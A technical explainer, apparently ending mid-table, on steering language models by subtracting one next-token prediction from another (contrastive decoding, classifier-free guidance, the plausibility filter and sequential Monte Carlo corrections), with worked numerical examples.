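# Steering language models with the difference between their own predictions

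## Next-token prediction and the origin of the subtraction

Contrastive decoding and classifier-free guidance steer a language model while it generates text, without retraining it. A language model predicts how a text will continue one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on everything that comes before, including any instructions. Both methods compute two predictions for the same next token, subtract one from the other, and use the difference to influence which token is chosen. In many versions, a single model makes both predictions, for example once with an instruction and once without it. The difference is then how much more or less likely the instruction makes each possible next token, and adding a multiple of it to the model's prediction strengthens the instruction's effect.

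The subtraction came from text generation, where researchers wanted to get rid of dull, repetitive prose, and from image generation, where they wanted pictures that matched their labels more closely.

### From scores to words

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual size of that vocabulary at the order of ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. At each step the model computes a score for every one of them. This score, the logit, can be any positive or negative number. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

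p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. A logit equals the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant that all tokens share, so subtracting logits ranks tokens in the same order as subtracting log-probabilities.

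Subtracting one log-probability from another gives the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If an instruction makes a token ten times as likely, the difference is the logarithm of 10, about 2.3, whether the probability rose from 1% to 10% or from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand. This makes the subtraction sensitive to faint influences, but it can also give absurd tokens high scores, so many of these methods first discard tokens that are too improbable (the plausibility filter).

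The model predicts each token from its context, which is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. It supplies only the probabilities, and the software picks a token in a separate step. That token is added to the context, and the model predicts again. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling picks one at random, which Aboulalaâ compares to throwing a dart at a line divided into segments whose lengths are proportional to the tokens' probabilities.

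Greedy decoding tends to repeat itself, because each likely token changes the context in a way that makes the same choice likely again. Pure sampling sometimes picks implausible tokens. If these together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and the model predicts every later token from a context that includes the mistake. Common remedies change the probabilities before sampling. Temperature divides all logits by a constant to make the distribution sharper or flatter, and nucleus sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of, say, 95%. Subtracting a second prediction can change the order of the remaining tokens, which neither remedy does, so the third most likely token may become the most likely.

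Pretraining on a large body of text produces a model that continues documents, and a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. To make a chat model, developers then apply post-training. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, names its two main forms: fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal favours some outputs over others. Post-training shifts the logits so that the opening of a helpful reply becomes likely after a question, which gives the model a default assistant manner without being asked for it. An operator can ask for something else in a system prompt, the instruction placed before a conversation, but the default is persistent. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) observed in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* that chat models of the time, such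 as Alpaca, often ignored changes to their default system prompt.

### A large model minus a small one

The name contrastive decoding goes back to work on the loops and the drift described above. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, ran two models side by side: a large one, which they called the expert, and a small one from the same family, the amateur. One of their pairs was OPT-13B, with 13 billion parameters, and OPT-125M, about a hundred times smaller. They scored each token that survived the plausibility filter by

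log p(large model) − log p(small model)

and searched for the continuation with the highest total.

The original reason for subtracting a small model's predictions from a large model's was that repetition, topic drift and self-contradiction occur in both but are more common in small models. Both models may rank a repetitive token first, but the large model is often less confident and leaves some probability for better alternatives. The subtraction moves those alternatives up the ranking. In the paper's illustration, the large model puts much of its probability on repeating "Hawaii" and "Honolulu" from the preceding text. The correct continuation, "1961", has a probability of only 0.1, but it ranks first by a clear margin after the subtraction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares the operation to removing background noise from a recording.

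Averages over Wikipedia text support this account. The large model alone gave repetitive text a log-probability of −0.79 per token and human text −3.20, so searching for the most probable text leads to repetition. The contrastive score reversed the order, giving repetitive text 0.21 and human text 0.62. However, text produced by ordinary sampling from the model scored 0.59, so the score separates repetition from normal prose far better than human from machine writing.

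Li and colleagues also asked people to compare continuations of news, Wikipedia and story openings. On average, raters preferred contrastive decoding to nucleus sampling 2.6 times as often as the reverse for coherence, and 1.4 times as often for fluency. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) then compared contrastive decoding with contrastive search, which Su had helped to develop. Contrastive search uses one model and penalises candidate tokens whose internal representations resemble those of earlier tokens, without subtracting a second prediction. Four graders judged texts for 150 prompts and preferred contrastive search in 65% to 68.5% of cases, depending on the domain, against 29.5% to 33% for contrastive decoding. Subtraction was therefore perhaps not the best of the several remedies for repetition available in 2022.

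The choice of small model mattered a good deal, because a useful reference has the large model's faults in a stronger form. When Li and colleagues used the same model with the same context on both sides, the contrast vanished and the text became highly repetitive. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, also worked poorly, because its errors were too unlike the large model's. In summarization, where the small model's likeliest output was already good, subtracting it lowered the scores.

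Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) had already trained such a reference in *DExperts*. They fine-tuned one model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones, then added the difference between the two models' logits to those of an unmodified model. All these experiments used older models (GPT-2, OPT and GPT-3), so their figures are a poor guide to the size of any gain on a 2026 chat model.

### A picture with its label and without it

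In image generation, the second prediction came from the same network. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of many steps, using a network that predicts which part of the current image is noise. A model trained on labelled pictures can also take a label into account, such as "malamute", a breed of sled dog. An earlier technique, classifier guidance, needed a separate classifier, trained on noisy images, to push every step towards pictures that fit the label.

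Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier. During training they replaced the label with an empty marker in a random share of the examples (10% or 20% worked about equally well, 50% worse). One network thereby learned to predict noise both with and without a label. To generate a picture, they ran it both ways at every step and combined the results:

guided prediction = (1 + w) × prediction with label − w × prediction without label

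By Bayes' rule, the probability that a picture deserves a label is proportional to the probability of the picture given the label, divided by its probability without one. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, so the difference between the two predictions acts as a classifier. Ho and Salimans cautioned that the network's predictions are only estimates and that, in general, no actual classifier corresponds to their difference. The case for the method therefore had to come from experiments.

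In the experiments, stronger guidance produced images that were easier to recognise but less varied, such as malamutes that looked increasingly alike. On small 64 × 64 pixel images, raising w from 0.1 to 4 increased the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier can label pictures with confidence, from 66 to 260. Over the same range, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares sets of generated and real pictures and is better when lower, worsened from 1.55 to 26. The method also needs two passes through the network per step. On larger images, with roughly equal computation for sampling, its best distance was 3.02, slightly worse than the 2.97 of classifier guidance.

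### The same model under another condition

Text researchers had already subtracted one prediction from another using the same model for both, without the diffusion mathematics. *Coherence boosting* (Whitammer, Wang and Jojic, 2021) contrasted a model's prediction from the full text with its prediction from only the last few words. In one example, a speaker gives her name as Natasha, and her partner later asks for it again. With the full dialogue as context, the model ranks "Alex" first at 1.9% and "Natasha" second at 1.7%. With only the recent words, "Natasha" falls to 3,358th place at 0.0042%. Multiplying the full-context log-probabilities by 1.5 and subtracting half of the short-context ones raises "Natasha" to 20.5% and leaves "Alex" at 2.2%.

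The gain also appeared on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. A GPT-2 model with 350 million parameters went from 57.3% to 73.5% correct. The best weight for the subtracted prediction shrank as models grew, from 0.6 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2 for the largest GPT-3. Whitammer and colleagues concluded that larger models make better use of distant context and need less correction. Much stronger models may therefore not gain as much, at least on this task.

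In the same year, *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) used a second prompt that encouraged the unwanted behaviour, such as an opening line saying that the text contains a threat. The method then lowered the probability, in the real output, of words that this prompt made more likely.

Sanchez and colleagues connected this practice to diffusion guidance. An image model has to learn during training how to work without a label, but a user can leave out a language model's prompt without extra training, because the model has already trained on stretches of text with all sorts of beginnings. The subtracted prediction can also have a prompt of its own. In one experiment, they subtracted the prediction under a chatbot's default system prompt from the prediction under a version edited to request, for instance, a sad reply.

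In the general form, the target condition is the prompt or context to strengthen, and the reference condition is the one whose prediction is subtracted. The contrast is the target logits minus the reference logits, token by token. The method multiplies the contrast by the guidance strength, α, and adds the result to the target logits. The guidance strength corresponds to w in the image formula.

| Work | Prediction added | Prediction subtracted | What differs |
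|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Model trained on non-toxic text | Model trained on toxic text | Model |
| Schick and colleagues | Ordinary prompt | Prompt inviting the unwanted behaviour | Condition |
| Whitammer and colleagues | Full context | Last few words | Condition |
| Li and colleagues | Large model, full prompt | Small model, last token of the prompt | Both |
| Ho and Salimans | Image with label | Image without label | Condition |
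| Sanchez and colleagues | Prompt | No prompt, or another prompt | Condition |

In their main experiments, Li and colleagues changed both the model and the condition, because the small model saw only the last token of the prompt. Shortening the prompt seems to have contributed little, because raters favoured the shortened prompt for coherence in 42% of comparisons and the full prompt in 40%.

Two models differ in size and in what they have learned, and the contrast between them contains all of those differences, including unwanted ones. Wang and colleagues point to evidence that smaller models are less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. Subtracting a small model's predictions from a large model's could therefore make the large model more sycophantic. When one model is run in two contexts, the contrast comes entirely from the difference in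 context, which the user can choose by writing a sentence. This takes more computation, because the second pass goes through the large model instead of a small one.

### Where the family stands in 2026

The two lines of work have since merged in practice. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) combines same-model guidance with a plausibility threshold modelled on the one in two-model contrastive decoding. Wang and colleagues treat contrastive decoding as one of three main families of modern decoding methods, alongside guided decoding, which relies on an outside score or rule, and parallel decoding, which is mainly used for speed. Their definition of contrastive decoding covers any pair of predictions, including those from different layers of one network.

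Image generators use classifier-free guidance widely, but *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that it has not become common in running large language models. The newest contrastive methods in the survey's chronological table date from 2024. Wang and colleagues also list unsolved problems: researchers still pick the contrasting examples by hand, good results can take laborious tuning, and there is little theory. One analysis they cite treats the large-minus-small subtraction as an extrapolation towards a hypothetical, even larger model, and finds that it can miss the most obvious answers because the ordinary model already gives them a high probability.

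## The guidance formula, for one token and for a whole text

As a formula, the guidance rule for each step is:

guided logits = target logits + α × (target logits − reference logits)

Softmax exponentiates the logits, so adding logits multiplies probabilities and subtracting logits divides them. For a token v, the result is

p_guided(v) = (1/Z) × p_target(v)^(1+α) / p_reference(v)^α

The normaliser Z is the sum of p_target^(1+α) / p_reference^α over the whole vocabulary. The two formulas are equivalent because collecting terms in the first gives (1+α) log p_target(v) − α log p_reference(v), plus constants that softmax cancels. For a single token, Z only makes the probabilities add up to 1, but it matters for texts of two or more tokens.

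At α = 0 the formula returns the target prediction, and at α = −1 it returns the reference prediction. Values in between blend the two, and α = −0.5 gives their geometric mean. Guidance usually means α above 0, which moves the result past the target, away from the reference.

Papers write the rule in different ways. Sanchez and colleagues start from the reference and go past the target:

guided logits = reference logits + γ × (target logits − reference logits)

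Setting γ = 1 + α turns this into the first formula, so a γ of 1.5 is a guidance strength of 0.5. The same letter can stand for either quantity. Ho and Salimans use w for α, while *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (Rojas, Lai and colleagues, 2025) uses w, and in one place ω, for 1 + α. The safest way to tell which convention a paper follows is to find the value that turns guidance off, which is 0 in the first convention and 1 in the second.

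### A six-year-old on the melting point of iron

Suppose a system prompt tells a chat model to play a six-year-old, and a user asks for the melting point of iron, which is 1538 °C. The reference is the same model without the persona. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the reply can start with one of only three tokens. All the probabilities are invented.

| Token | Reference | Target | Target ÷ reference | Guided, α = 1 | Guided, α = 2 |
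|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1538 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| hot | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| dunno | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

For α = 1, the formula squares each target probability and divides it by the reference probability. This gives 0.3125 for "1538", 0.60 for "hot" and 0.80 for "dunno". Their sum, 1.7125, is Z, and dividing each number by Z gives the probabilities in the table.

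Even without guidance, the persona prompt makes "dunno" four times as likely. However, "1538" starts so far ahead that it remains the most likely token, so under greedy decoding the six-year-old persona would still give the melting point of iron. As α rises, "hot" overtakes "1538" at about 0.44, and "dunno" overtakes "hot" at about 0.58.

Temperature could not produce either change, because dividing every logit by the same positive constant does not change their order. At a temperature of 0.5, "1538" would rise from 0.50 to 0.66, and at a very high temperature all three tokens would approach one third but stay in the same order. Guidance adds a different amount to each logit, here −0.47α for "1538", 0.69α for "hot" and 1.39α for "dunno". A token with a large contrast can therefore overtake one that started with a higher logit.

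Temperature is a special case of guidance. If the reference gave every token the same probability, dividing by it would make no difference, leaving p_target^(1+α), which is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of 1/(1+α). A nearly uniform reference therefore makes the output sharper without specifically strengthening the effect of the condition.

Influences that the two predictions share, such as grammar, the question and much of the model's knowledge, cancel in the contrast. If an influence multiplies a token's probability by the same factor under both conditions, the ratio of the token's two probabilities stays the same relative to the other tokens' ratios. The shared influence remains in the target logits, which is why guided text usually stays grammatical, but α does not amplify it.

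*Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of this in models that produce pictures token by token, as language models produce text. The tokens these models ranked highest mostly repeated earlier ones, both with and without the text prompt. Greedy decoding from the target logits alone therefore gave pictures of almost a single colour, while greedy decoding from the contrast alone gave pictures crowded with texture. Adding a moderate multiple of the contrast to the target logits gave a normal picture of, for example, a bowl of oranges.

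Zhou and colleagues also proved, for a simplified network with a single attention layer, that good training does not remove this preference for repetition. The preference comes from the training pictures, which contain large plain areas where the next token usually equals the last one. Although the cancellation works the same way for pictures and text, this explanation may not tell us much about text, because it depends on a property of pictures and, as they note, text models do well without guidance.

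### The ratio as a classifier

The ratio in the table's fourth column also has a meaning in probability theory. Write c for the condition, here "the speaker is six years old". With everything said so far taken as known, Bayes' rule relates the next token v to the condition:

p(v | c) = p(v) × p(c | v) / p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of the condition before the token appears, and p(c | v) is its probability afterwards. Dividing both sides by p(v) gives

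p(v | c) / p(v) = p(c | v) / p(c)

The left side is the target probability divided by the reference probability. On the right side, p(c) is the same for every token. The ratio is therefore proportional to the output of a classifier that reads the text up to and including v and estimates how likely it is that a six-year-old is speaking. Put into the guidance formula, this gives

p_guided(v) ∝ p(v) × p(c | v)^(1+α)

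where ∝ means "proportional to". Ordinary prompting counts the classifier's verdict once, and α = 1 counts it twice, by squaring it.

If one speaker in ten were six years old, hearing "1538" would lower the probability of a six-year-old from 10% to 6.25%. Hearing "hot" would raise it to 20%, and "dunno" to 40%. Weighted by how often each token occurs without the persona, these three figures average 10%, as they should. But if one speaker in three were six, "dunno" would raise the probability to 133%, which is impossible. The Bayes reading is exact only if the reference is a true average over all possible speakers, including the six-year-olds. A chat model without a persona prompt answers as the default assistant instead of averaging over speakers, so Ho and Salimans' caution about the implied classifier applies here.

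With a second prompt as the reference, the ratio is proportional to p(c | v) / p(c′ | v), the odds of condition c against the alternative c′. It therefore compares only these two conditions. "Dunno" fits a six-year-old much better than it fits a helpful assistant, but it would fit a bored teenager just as well. Guidance against the assistant prompt therefore favours words that are unlike an assistant's, whether or not they are specifically childlike.

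Guidance can also give too much probability to very rare tokens. In the iron example, if the persona raised a token's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, guidance at α = 2 would raise it to about 18%. The plausibility filter removes such tokens, but *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* acknowledges that it departs from the probabilistic interpretation.

Guidance can also use a separately trained classifier. *Margin-calibrated Classifier Guidance for Property-driven Synthesis Planning* (2026) applies one to a model that writes out the ingredients of a chemical reaction token by token. At every step, the classifier scores each candidate next token, and the software combines these scores with the model's logits. This is difficult because the classifier has to estimate a property of the complete reaction from an unfinished one. The implicit classifier in classifier-free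 guidance also has to do this: it must estimate from "dunno" alone whether the finished answer will sound like a six-year-old's. Even when its estimate is correct, it can be the wrong number to use, as a text of two tokens shows.

### Two tokens instead of one

The guidance formula can also apply to whole texts. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so one can write

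P_guided(text) ∝ P_target(text)^(1+α) / P_reference(text)^α

Researchers call this the tilted distribution. It differs from the distribution produced by applying the one-token rule repeatedly, because that rule divides by a new normaliser at every step, and the size of the normaliser depends on the text so far. Several papers have treated the two distributions as the same.

Take texts of two tokens. The first token is A or B, each with probability 0.5 under both conditions. The second token is x or y, again with probability 0.5 each, with one exception: after B, the target gives x a probability of 0.9 and y a probability of 0.1. At α = 1, the possible texts have these probabilities:

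| Text | Reference | Target | Whole-text formula | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A x | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| A y | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| B x | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| B y | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Texts sampled from the whole-text formula start with B 62% of the time, compared with 50% under step-by-step guidance. The two conditions agree at the first token, so step-by-step guidance has no contrast to amplify there. At the second token after B, the formula gives 0.9²/0.5 = 1.62 for x and 0.1²/0.5 = 0.02 for y, which must be divided by their sum, 1.64, to become probabilities. After A, the corresponding sum is 1. The difference between these sums has no effect in step-by-step guidance, because the first token has already been chosen. The whole-text formula normalises only once, over all four texts, so B is favoured over A by 1.64 to 1. The gap between the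 two methods widens as guidance gets stronger. At α = 2, the whole-text formula gives B a probability of 0.74, while step-by-step guidance still gives 0.50.

The classifier reading explains where the 1.64 comes from. After token B, token x multiplies the probability of the condition by 1.8, and y multiplies it by 0.2. The reference produces x and y equally often, so the average factor is 1, and B by itself leaves the probability unchanged. At α = 1, step-by-step guidance squares this average, which gives 1 again. The whole-text formula instead squares each factor first, and the average of 3.24 and 0.04 is 1.64. For any α above 0, the average of the powers is at least as large as the power of the average. The two are equal only if the rest of the text provides no more information about the condition.

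In their equation 6, Sanchez and colleagues state that the product of the guided token probabilities is proportional to P(text | prompt)^γ / P(text)^(γ−1), which is the whole-text formula in their notation. This is wrong for texts longer than one token, because it requires the product of the normalisers to be the same for every text. In the example, where γ is 2, that product is 1 for texts that start with A and 1.64 for texts that start with B. Equation 6 would give B a probability of 0.62, but the rule they actually run, in their next equation, gives it 0.50.

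Their measurements come from running the step-by-step rule, so they do not depend on equation 6. Many of their benchmarks also called for answers of only one or two tokens, which are too short for much of a gap to arise. The error does affect the explanation of longer outputs, such as chatbot replies.

*Progress by Pieces* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on generating images token by token, takes the same step. It notes that the whole-sample reading of guidance is generally incorrect for diffusion models, but then gives the equivalent proportionality for token-by-token models without a similar warning.

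*Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models* (2026) describes more accurately what guidance does at each step. (An autoregressive model predicts each token from those before it.) Suppose every complete sequence has an outcome, and every outcome has a reward. Candidates for the next token can be compared by their expected reward, assuming that the unmodified model writes everything that follows. By Bayes' rule, this expected reward is a weighted sum of guidance ratios, one for each outcome. In reinforcement learning, this kind of step is called policy improvement. It improves the current choice while assuming the old behaviour from then on.

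Under that assumption, it is correct to favor neither A nor B, because B is as likely to lead away from the condition as towards it when the reference writes the second token. Choosing B helps only if guidance will also steer the second token, which the calculation at the first token doesn't take into account.

### Is the whole-text distribution the better one?

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, showed how much the choice between applying the formula to each token and to the whole text can matter. They combined two prompts on GPT-2, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", hoping for people who are both. They multiplied the two predictions, each with a weight of 0.5, instead of dividing one by the other. This is the guidance formula at α = −0.5. They generated 200 completions and scored each in two ways, by multiplying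 and renormalising at every token and by multiplying the probabilities of the complete texts.

The token-by-token formula scored completions such as "a great guy" too high and "Carl Sagan" too low. The word "a" is a likely next token after both prompts, even though few of the sentences that start with it fit both. For comparison, Chan and colleagues scored the same completions under a prompt that asked for a favourite "physicist and author". The whole-text scores correlated at 0.958 with this prompt's probabilities, while the token-by-token scores correlated at 0.090, which is indistinguishable from zero.

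The example involves one small, old model and a task chosen to show the problem. Its error is also the opposite of the one in guidance. When the formula multiplies two predictions, the normaliser is at most 1 and shrinks as they disagree, so ignoring it overrates openings after which the predictions under the two prompts differ. When the formula divides by the reference, the normaliser is at least 1 and grows with disagreement, so step-by-step guidance underrates those openings. It may miss a neutral first sentence that would have led to a very characteristic second one.

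Whole-text guidance may not define a probability distribution when texts can be of any length. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, point out that the distribution exists only if the model's probability times the score, summed over all texts, is finite. An upper bound on the score guarantees this, but the guidance ratio, which serves as the score here, has no such bound.

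Suppose that both conditions end the text with probability 1% at every step, and otherwise choose between x and y as they did after B. At α = 1, each extra token then multiplies the combined weight of all texts of that length by 0.99 × 1.64, or about 1.62, so the sum over all lengths diverges. With a length limit the distribution exists, but nearly all of its probability goes to texts close to the limit. The whole-text formula precisely defines what one might expect repeated guidance to do, but samples from it would not necessarily be better writing.

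### Correcting the gap with many drafts

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) is a standard way to bring step-by-step sampling closer to a whole-text distribution. The software writes several drafts, called particles, at once. Each draft grows by the usual step-by-step rule and has a weight that starts at 1. At every step, the software multiplies the draft's weight by that step's normaliser, which it has already computed. When the weights become very unequal, the software draws a new set of drafts from the old one, with chances proportional to the weights, and makes the weights equal again. This focuses computation on promising drafts by copying them and dropping poor ones.

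With 1,000 drafts of the two-token text, about 500 start with A and 500 with B. The second step gives each B draft a weight of 1.64 and leaves each A draft at 1. The B drafts then have 820 of the total weight of 1,320, or 62%, matching the whole-text formula. With a single draft, reweighting has no effect, so the method reduces to ordinary guidance.

In general, SMC approaches the whole-text distribution as the number of drafts grows. How many drafts it needs depends on how well the step-by-step rule anticipates the rest of the text. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies this for outputs that must follow a fixed format, such as JSON. The common method blocks any token that would immediately break the format. A model can then keep opening new brackets, each allowed, until it has no room left to close them. The paper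 builds step-by-step rules that account for possible endings, and SMC needed significantly fewer drafts with these rules.

Results are mixed on whether the correction improves the output. In one experiment, Chan and colleagues asked Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, to sort lists of words under two prompts. Multiplying the two predictions token by token gave 26.2% correct answers, no more than the better prompt alone. SMC with ten drafts raised this to 28.5%, although the margins of error (±1.6 and ±1.1 points) overlap slightly. The researchers also found that, for products, closer approximations to the whole-text distribution mostly had higher accuracy.

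The extra running time was moderate. On a task that required JSON output, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters took 0.33 seconds per problem with one prompt and 1.93 seconds with two prompts combined token by token. SMC with ten drafts took 4.62 seconds.

Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, found no useful difference between the step-by-step rule and SMC. Their method has a model reason through a programming problem several times and then write one answer from tokens that are likely after all of those lines of reasoning. In a test with four lines of reasoning and eight drafts, SMC resampled 2.74 times per problem on average, so the weights did diverge. Even so, of the 62 problems for which both versions produced a usable program, the two programs were identical in 41 and differed only in variable names or imports in 15. The researchers read the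 remaining six pairs and found the same logic in each. They kept the step-by-step rule as their main method because it takes less compute.

These results are compatible. When every condition leads to the same solution, as several lines of reasoning about one programming problem often do, the normalisers mostly reweight different wordings of one answer. The choice of opening matters more when the conditions favour different continuations, as with the physicist and the author. Loula and colleagues studied another such case, in which a model had to satisfy constraints on code, database queries and molecules. They attributed part of their accuracy gains to this reweighting and the rest to resampling and additional checks that were too slow to run on every candidate token. Their best methods also came closest to the intended whole-text distribution.

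None of these text experiments subtracted a reference, so they are only indirect evidence about guidance with α above 0. Subtraction is probably harder to correct, because the normaliser of guidance can become very large when the reference gives a token almost no probability, while the normaliser of a product cannot exceed 1. A few drafts could then take nearly all the weight, leaving SMC with little variety.

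The most direct test comes from image generation. *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues, 2025) describes classifier-free guidance as a simple heuristic that samples only approximately from the intended distribution. The paper derives weights for diffusion models that play the same role as the normalisers above, and reports that SMC with these weights improved guidance from text prompts. This result supports the correction in principle, but diffusion models refine a whole picture at each step, so it does not show that guided chatbot replies would also improve.

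### Models that fill in blanks

Masked diffusion models, a newer kind of text model, start with a row of blanks, or masks, and fill them in over many steps, in no fixed order. Guidance works here too, by comparing the model's predictions for a blank with and without the condition. Much of the recent theory of guidance was developed for these models.

Rojas and colleagues worked out the exact result for very short texts. With a single token, guidance samples the tilted distribution exactly, which matches the one-token formula for ordinary language models. In existing implementations, however, the normaliser Z affects how fast the model fills in blanks as well as which tokens it chooses. If Z is 1.64, a guided model has only about 32% of its blanks left when an unguided one would still have half. Filling in too much too early leads to numerical errors and lower quality. Dividing by the normaliser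 at each step fixes this and requires changing only one line of code. The same division loses information in left-to-right guidance, but here it stabilises guidance by keeping the normaliser from changing the speed of generation.

With two tokens, the outcome depends on when guidance is strong. If the strength changes during generation, the result is a mixture of several distributions, weighted by how long each strength applied. Strong guidance lowered quality early in generation, while most of the text was still blank, but improved it late. Rojas and colleagues confirmed the benefit of their corrected rule in experiments with images and text.

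*What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) found that the distribution guidance samples from differs from the tilted distribution at every guidance strength above zero. The paper also reports that the best strength in practice is usually positive but small. It suggests that guidance may work partly by offsetting errors in the model's predictions, but leaves a proof to future work. For diffusion models that work with continuous values, as most image generators do, *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) likewise states that guidance does not sample the tilted distribution.

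*Discrete Feynman-Kac Correctors* (Hasan, Ohanesian and colleagues, 2026) extends the SMC correction to masked models. Its targets include p₁^γ × p₂^(1−γ), which is the guidance formula when γ = 1 + α. One pass through each network per step gives both the prediction and the weights. For language models, the paper applies the correction to sharpening a single prediction to write better code and to multiplying predictions to handle longer prompts, so it also leaves open how the correction affects guided text.

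## The filter against implausible tokens, and how much of the gain it explains

The plausibility filter looks only at the target prediction. It keeps a token v if

p_target(v) ≥ β × p_target(most likely token)

and sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, so that no contrast, however large, can bring it back. At β = 0 every token passes. At β = 1 only the most likely one does, which amounts to greedy decoding. Li and colleagues introduced the rule with β = 0.1, and later work has mostly kept that value. A token then has to be at least a tenth as likely as the leader, which means that its logit can be at most about 2.3 lower.

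### A nonsense token in the six-year-old's answer

Suppose the melting-point example has a fourth token, a scrap of computer code, with a probability of 0.001 under the persona prompt and 0.00001 by default. Guidance at α = 2 gives it a weight of 0.001³/0.00001² = 10, compared with 0.2 for "1538", 1.2 for "hot" and 3.2 for "dunno". After normalising, its probability is 69%, up from 0.1% under the persona prompt alone. A filter at β = 0.1 sets the threshold at 0.05, a tenth of the 0.50 that the persona prompt gives "1538". The code token's 0.001 is far below that, so the filter removes it and the other three tokens return to the probabilities they had before it was added.

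In an example about Hawaii from Li and colleagues, the large model gave "NetMessage" a probability of about three in a billion, but this was still some 37,500 times the probability the small model gave it. "NetMessage" therefore had the highest contrast, well above the correct "1961". Without the filter, their method produced gibberish, and its score on MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

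Their method depends on the filter more than guidance does, because it ranks tokens by the contrast alone. For example, the word "unicorn" consists of two tokens, and after "unic" both models give "orn" a probability near 0.99. The contrast is then almost zero, and bad continuations score higher. The filter solves this by leaving "orn" as the only candidate. Guidance would rank "orn" first even without the filter, because its formula also includes the target logits, so some guidance methods omit the filter. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) points out that context-aware decoding, which contrasts predictions with and without a document, is one of them. Filtering therefore explains none of that method's gains.

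Because the filter uses only probability, it also discards some good tokens. Suppose the persona raises the probability of "um" from 0.002 to 0.04. That is a factor of twenty, more than for "dunno", and "um" is a good way for a six-year-old to begin. Without the filter, "um" would become the most likely token at α = 2, but the filter discards it because 0.04 is just below the 0.05 threshold. The tokens at risk are those that the default manner suppresses most, which are often the ones guidance should bring out.

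The filter can also let bad tokens through when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. At the start of a story, the most likely token may have a probability of only 2%, so anything above 0.2% passes. If a poor token rises from 0.003% to 0.3%, guidance at α = 2 multiplies its probability by 10,000 before normalising, which easily makes it the most likely token. A higher β would remove more of these tokens, but also more good ones.

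### What the filter does on its own

The filter also changes ordinary sampling, without contrast. Asked whether a picture contains a cell phone, one model gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Sampling would give the wrong answer about once in eleven tries. With β = 0.1 the threshold is 9.12%, so the filter removes "yes" and the model always answers correctly. At this β, when a question has two possible answers, the filter removes the less likely one if its probability is below one in eleven, and sampling becomes greedy decoding.

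*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) examines methods meant to stop image-and-text models from hallucinating, which here means reporting objects that are not in the picture. Each method runs the model a second time under worse conditions and subtracts that prediction from the original one. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the picture, instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the parts of the picture that receive the least attention from the model. All three use the plausibility filter.

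Much of the evidence for these methods came from POPE, a test that asks whether a given object is in a picture. The right answer is "yes" exactly half the time. Yin and colleagues first ran the test with greedy decoding, where the filter alone can have no effect because the most likely token always passes. They also built two sham methods that have nothing to do with hallucination. One asks the model to answer "yes" if possible, and the other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The table gives their results for LLaVA-v1.5-7B on pictures from COCO and GQA. The questions about absent objects used randomly chosen objects for COCO and deliberately misleading ones for GQA.

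| Method (greedy decoding) | COCO accuracy | GQA accuracy | COCO "yes" | GQA "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 87.1% | 80.9% | 39.2% | 54.0% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 78.0% | 46.4% | 63.3% |
| SID | 87.9% | 79.9% | 42.3% | 57.8% |
| Sham: request for "yes" | 87.6% | 80.5% | 40.2% | 55.9% |
| Sham: close calls become "yes" | 89.6% | 76.4% | 44.2% | 65.9% |

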